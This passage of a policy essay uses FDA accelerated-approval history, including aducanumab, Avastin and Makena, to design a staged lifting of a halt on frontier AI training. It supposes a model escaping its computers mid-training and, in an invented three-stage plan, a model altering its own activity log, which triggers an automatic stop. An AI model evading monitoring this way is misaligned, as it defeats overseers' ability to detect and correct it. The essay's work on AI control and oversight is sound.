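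Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* reviewed approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines and gene and cell therapies. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 60 per cent of the approvals and were still running trials for 26 per cent. The other 14 per cent had been withdrawn, most often because the drug didn't help patients. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* reports similar figures, with 54 per cent confirmed and 13 per cent withdrawn.

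Full approval does not always confirm that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for slowing the disease and later won full approval. A third of them had shown neither benefit. Still, early access seems to have helped patients. Another study they cite credits it with 263,000 extra years of life among 911,000 cancer patients, an average of about three and a half months each.

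Many of the confirmatory trials ran late. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found 104 applications with unfinished trials in 2022. Companies had missed the original completion date for 35 of them, in four cases by more than five years (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). In January 2026, 24 trials were overdue, seven of them by more than a year (Dardouri and DiStefano, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*).

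A company that is already selling its drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 approvals that companies eventually confirmed, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, so a late trial is itself a warning that the drug may be less beneficial.

Safety studies also stall. When the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it ordered a further study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug may have caused liver damage, one of the dangers the study was meant to measure.

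### Taking permission back

In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer. Later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and in December 2010 the agency moved to withdraw its approval for that use. The maker, Genentech, appealed, and more than 400 patients, relatives and others wrote to the agency before a public hearing. The withdrawal took 11 months. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) quotes one official as saying that "it was Armageddon" and that the prospect of withdrawing an approval at times "scares the agency". Another official explained that a drug on sale gains a constituency of patients who believe it works and investors who need it to work.

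Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, took longer. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The maker asked for a hearing, which did not take place for two years, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

Fear of blame can explain this slowness as well as it explains slow approvals. As with saccharin, people knew what officials wanted to take from them, but nobody could identify the patients who would have done better on another treatment. A permission may therefore be hard to end even when the law treats it as temporary.

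The FDA has become much more willing to withdraw these approvals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that it withdrew six for cancer drugs between 1999 and 2021 and 25 more by April 2026. A 2022 law gave it a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require companies to start their confirmatory trials before approval. Pepaxto, the first drug whose maker fought a withdrawal under the new procedure, was off the market in seven months. On 30 September 2026 the agency withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

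The law can't account for the whole increase, which began before Congress passed it. Companies requested 92 per cent of the withdrawals that Ronnebaum counted, though often after the FDA had pressed them to. The new procedure has rarely been tested against a company that refuses.

### How aducanumab got approved

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can happen when officials choose the test after seeing the results. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identical trials, with 3,285 patients in total, to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. It stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The final data then showed a benefit in one trial and none in the other.

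The FDA's own reviewers disagreed about what this meant. According to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*, the clinical review called some of the successful trial's results "exceptionally persuasive", while the statistical review expressed doubt that the trial was still sound. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether that trial, viewed on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight of the eleven voted no and one voted yes.

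The agency then turned to a different measure, the amount of amyloid plaque (deposits of protein) in patients' brains. Aducanumab did reduce plaque, but the FDA had never asked the advisers whether a reduction made a benefit to patients likely. In June 2021, when patient groups were pressing for the drug, it granted accelerated approval based on the plaque reduction. Three advisers resigned. Biogen had nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. Medicare covered the drug only for patients in certain trials, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling it and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether aducanumab worked.

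Plaque may have been a better proxy than the critics thought. In 2023 a confirmatory trial showed that lecanemab, another drug that removes plaque, helped patients. But an agency that can choose among measures after a trial will often find one that a poor product passes. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one.

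This was not the FDA's usual practice. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems of this sort in only three, even though the inspectors had deliberately included ten that people had complained about. One of the three was eteplirsen, the muscular dystrophy drug that Woodcock approved over her staff's objections. Key FDA staff thought that patients would need at least 10 per cent of the normal level of dystrophin, a muscle protein, for a benefit to be likely, but patients in the trials had less than 1 per cent.

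The FDA's commissioner wrote that approving eteplirsen would not set a general precedent, as Sachs, Price and Zettler report in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*. The agency nevertheless approved three more drugs on similar evidence by 2021. A reviewer of one of these drugs doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. If a halt on frontier AI training were lifted in stages, one lenient decision could weaken every later test in the same way.

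### Ending a halt in steps

Regulators could lift a halt on AI training in stages, first permitting a single monitored project and then allowing other developers to train up to a set level. If warning signs appeared, regulators would reimpose the halt.

Accelerated approval suggests some changes to that plan. A drug company can sell its product at full price from the first day, so it has collected most of the reward by the time the confirmatory trial is due. In a staged exit, regulators could hold back the most valuable permissions until the evidence arrived, and cancel the early ones if it didn't. Someone other than the people who granted a permission should decide whether to end it. Herder proposes this separation for the FDA, with an independent body to design the confirmatory trials and judge which drugs had passed.

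The comparison with drugs fails if somebody steals the model, because no regulator can recall the copy. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that thieves take a dangerous model and do 100 units of harm, as much as mistakenly ending the whole halt. The expected loss from wrongly granting the limited permission then rises from 10 to 14.5. Society should require odds of 2.9 to 1, still far below 10 to 1. But the official now requires 52 to 1, just above the highest odds the tests can produce, and so will always refuse. Good security would therefore have to come before the first permission.

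Publishing a model's weights would have the same effect as letting them be stolen. Barnett and Scher warn that openly releasing highly capable models would greatly increase the danger from people who want to build biological weapons. The early stages would therefore have to forbid publication.

A step can also turn out larger than intended. Suppose a stage allows ten times the computing power of the one before. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years the new allowance permits 90 times as much effective computing as the old one did. The body would have to lower the allowance as algorithms improved, which developers would resent.

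A dangerous ability might appear after even a small step. Doctors can raise the dose of a drug gradually and watch the patient, but a model might become able to break out of its computers halfway through a single training run, and testing only at the end would then be too late. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should approve large training runs and data centres as well as finished models, because development is itself risky.

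### Tests agreed before the halt

If governments wrote the conditions for each step before the halt began, an official who refused permission after a developer had met the conditions would visibly be breaking an agreement. Suppose the official then bore 0.2 of the loss from a delay error instead of 0.05. The odds required for the limited permission, including the risk of theft, would fall from 52:1 to 13:1, and it would take five successful tests to reach them.

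One drug's history suggests that naming a test can end a long series of refusals. Stealth BioTherapeutics first applied in 2021 to sell a treatment for Barth syndrome, a disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States. Over three years the company dealt with four FDA review divisions and was refused repeatedly. In its last rejection, the agency suggested knee strength as a surrogate endpoint. The company reapplied on that basis in August 2025 and received accelerated approval in September. However, the FDA suggested the measure after seeing the trial data, which is the same fault as with aducanumab. It would have been better for everybody to agree on the measure in 2019.

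Fixed tests can also protect an official who is under pressure to approve, because the official can point to the failure. But regulators may still disregard that failure. In the confirmatory trial of Elevidys, the gene therapy that Prasad later tried to stop, treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 for patients given a placebo. The difference could have been due to chance, so the trial missed its main goal. The FDA gave the therapy full approval for children who could still walk, citing improvements on other measures.

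Such tests are much harder to write for AI than for drugs because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, AI's harms are much less well known. Tests written before a halt would probably be out of date by the end of it. The resumption body would need the power to add tests for new dangers, but officials who feared blame could use it to delay permission indefinitely.

As a safeguard, any tightening of the test could require published evidence of a new danger, a two-thirds vote and a date by which developers could take the new test. These rules would do less to stop officials from leaving the test unchanged and repeatedly ruling that a developer's evidence was incomplete, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. An outside laboratory should therefore decide whether a developer has passed.

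Developers might cheat as well. A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, or because its developer trained it for that test and little else. The body could publish the skill a test measures and the pass mark, but keep the questions secret and replace them often. Outsiders would then have to trust the testing laboratory when it reported a failure, so a second laboratory should be able to repeat the test.

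Agencies may resist such rules. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define which drug applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval, but the FDA didn't agree to do so.

### A three-stage exit

The plan below is an invented example. Each stage has a named test, somebody who decides, and a default outcome.

| Permission | Test | Who decides | If nobody decides | Whom the decider fears |
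|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1:** one monitored project trains up to ten times the halt's limit, offline | Break-in test: hired attackers spend three months trying to steal a dummy model, and fail | Expert panel, by simple majority | Permission starts 90 days after a pass | The public, if the real model escapes; the project's backers, if the panel refuses after a pass |
| **Stage 2:** licensed developers train up to the same level and sell access | Forecast test: for a year, the project's staff correctly predict how each new model will behave on a list of dangerous tasks | Governments, after the panel publishes its advice | Stage 1 continues | Developers still shut out; voters, if a model does harm |
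| **Stage 3:** the halt ends | Hidden-fault test: inspectors find every fault that an outside team has secretly built into a set of models | Legislatures | Stage 2 continues | Companies and customers who want better models |

Certain warning signs, such as a copied model or an altered activity log, would automatically move training back one stage, and only a panel vote could restore the permission.

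If the project passes the break-in test, training starts unless the panel objects, and a member who wants to refuse has to sign an objection to a public result. The panel's silence can count as permission here, much as it does for a first drug trial, because there is only one project, it is offline and it has already passed the test. But this default would be a mistake if the break-in test were weak, since theft is the one error at this stage that nobody could reverse.

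In the eighth month an inspector finds that a model has altered its own activity log, and training stops that day. No panel member had to order the stop, so it is the inspector who has to face the project's backers. They will say the alteration was a harmless software fault, and an inspector who expected that argument might have been tempted not to record the change. Inspectors should therefore work for a separate body, and the list of warning signs should leave them as little to interpret as possible.

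The automatic return would matter most in stage 2. By then businesses would depend on the new models, and an official who proposed taking them away would face the kind of anger the FDA faced over Avastin. The same customers would press for stage 3, perhaps hard enough to get the standard for entering it set too low. To guard against moving too soon, stage 2 has to continue by default until a legislature votes to end it.

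Stage 3 is also as large and as hard to reverse as ending the halt all at once, so dividing the exit into stages doesn't lower the standard it has to meet. The earlier stages do give officials several years of evidence that a complete halt would never have produced, but all of it comes from models weaker than those Stage 3 would allow.
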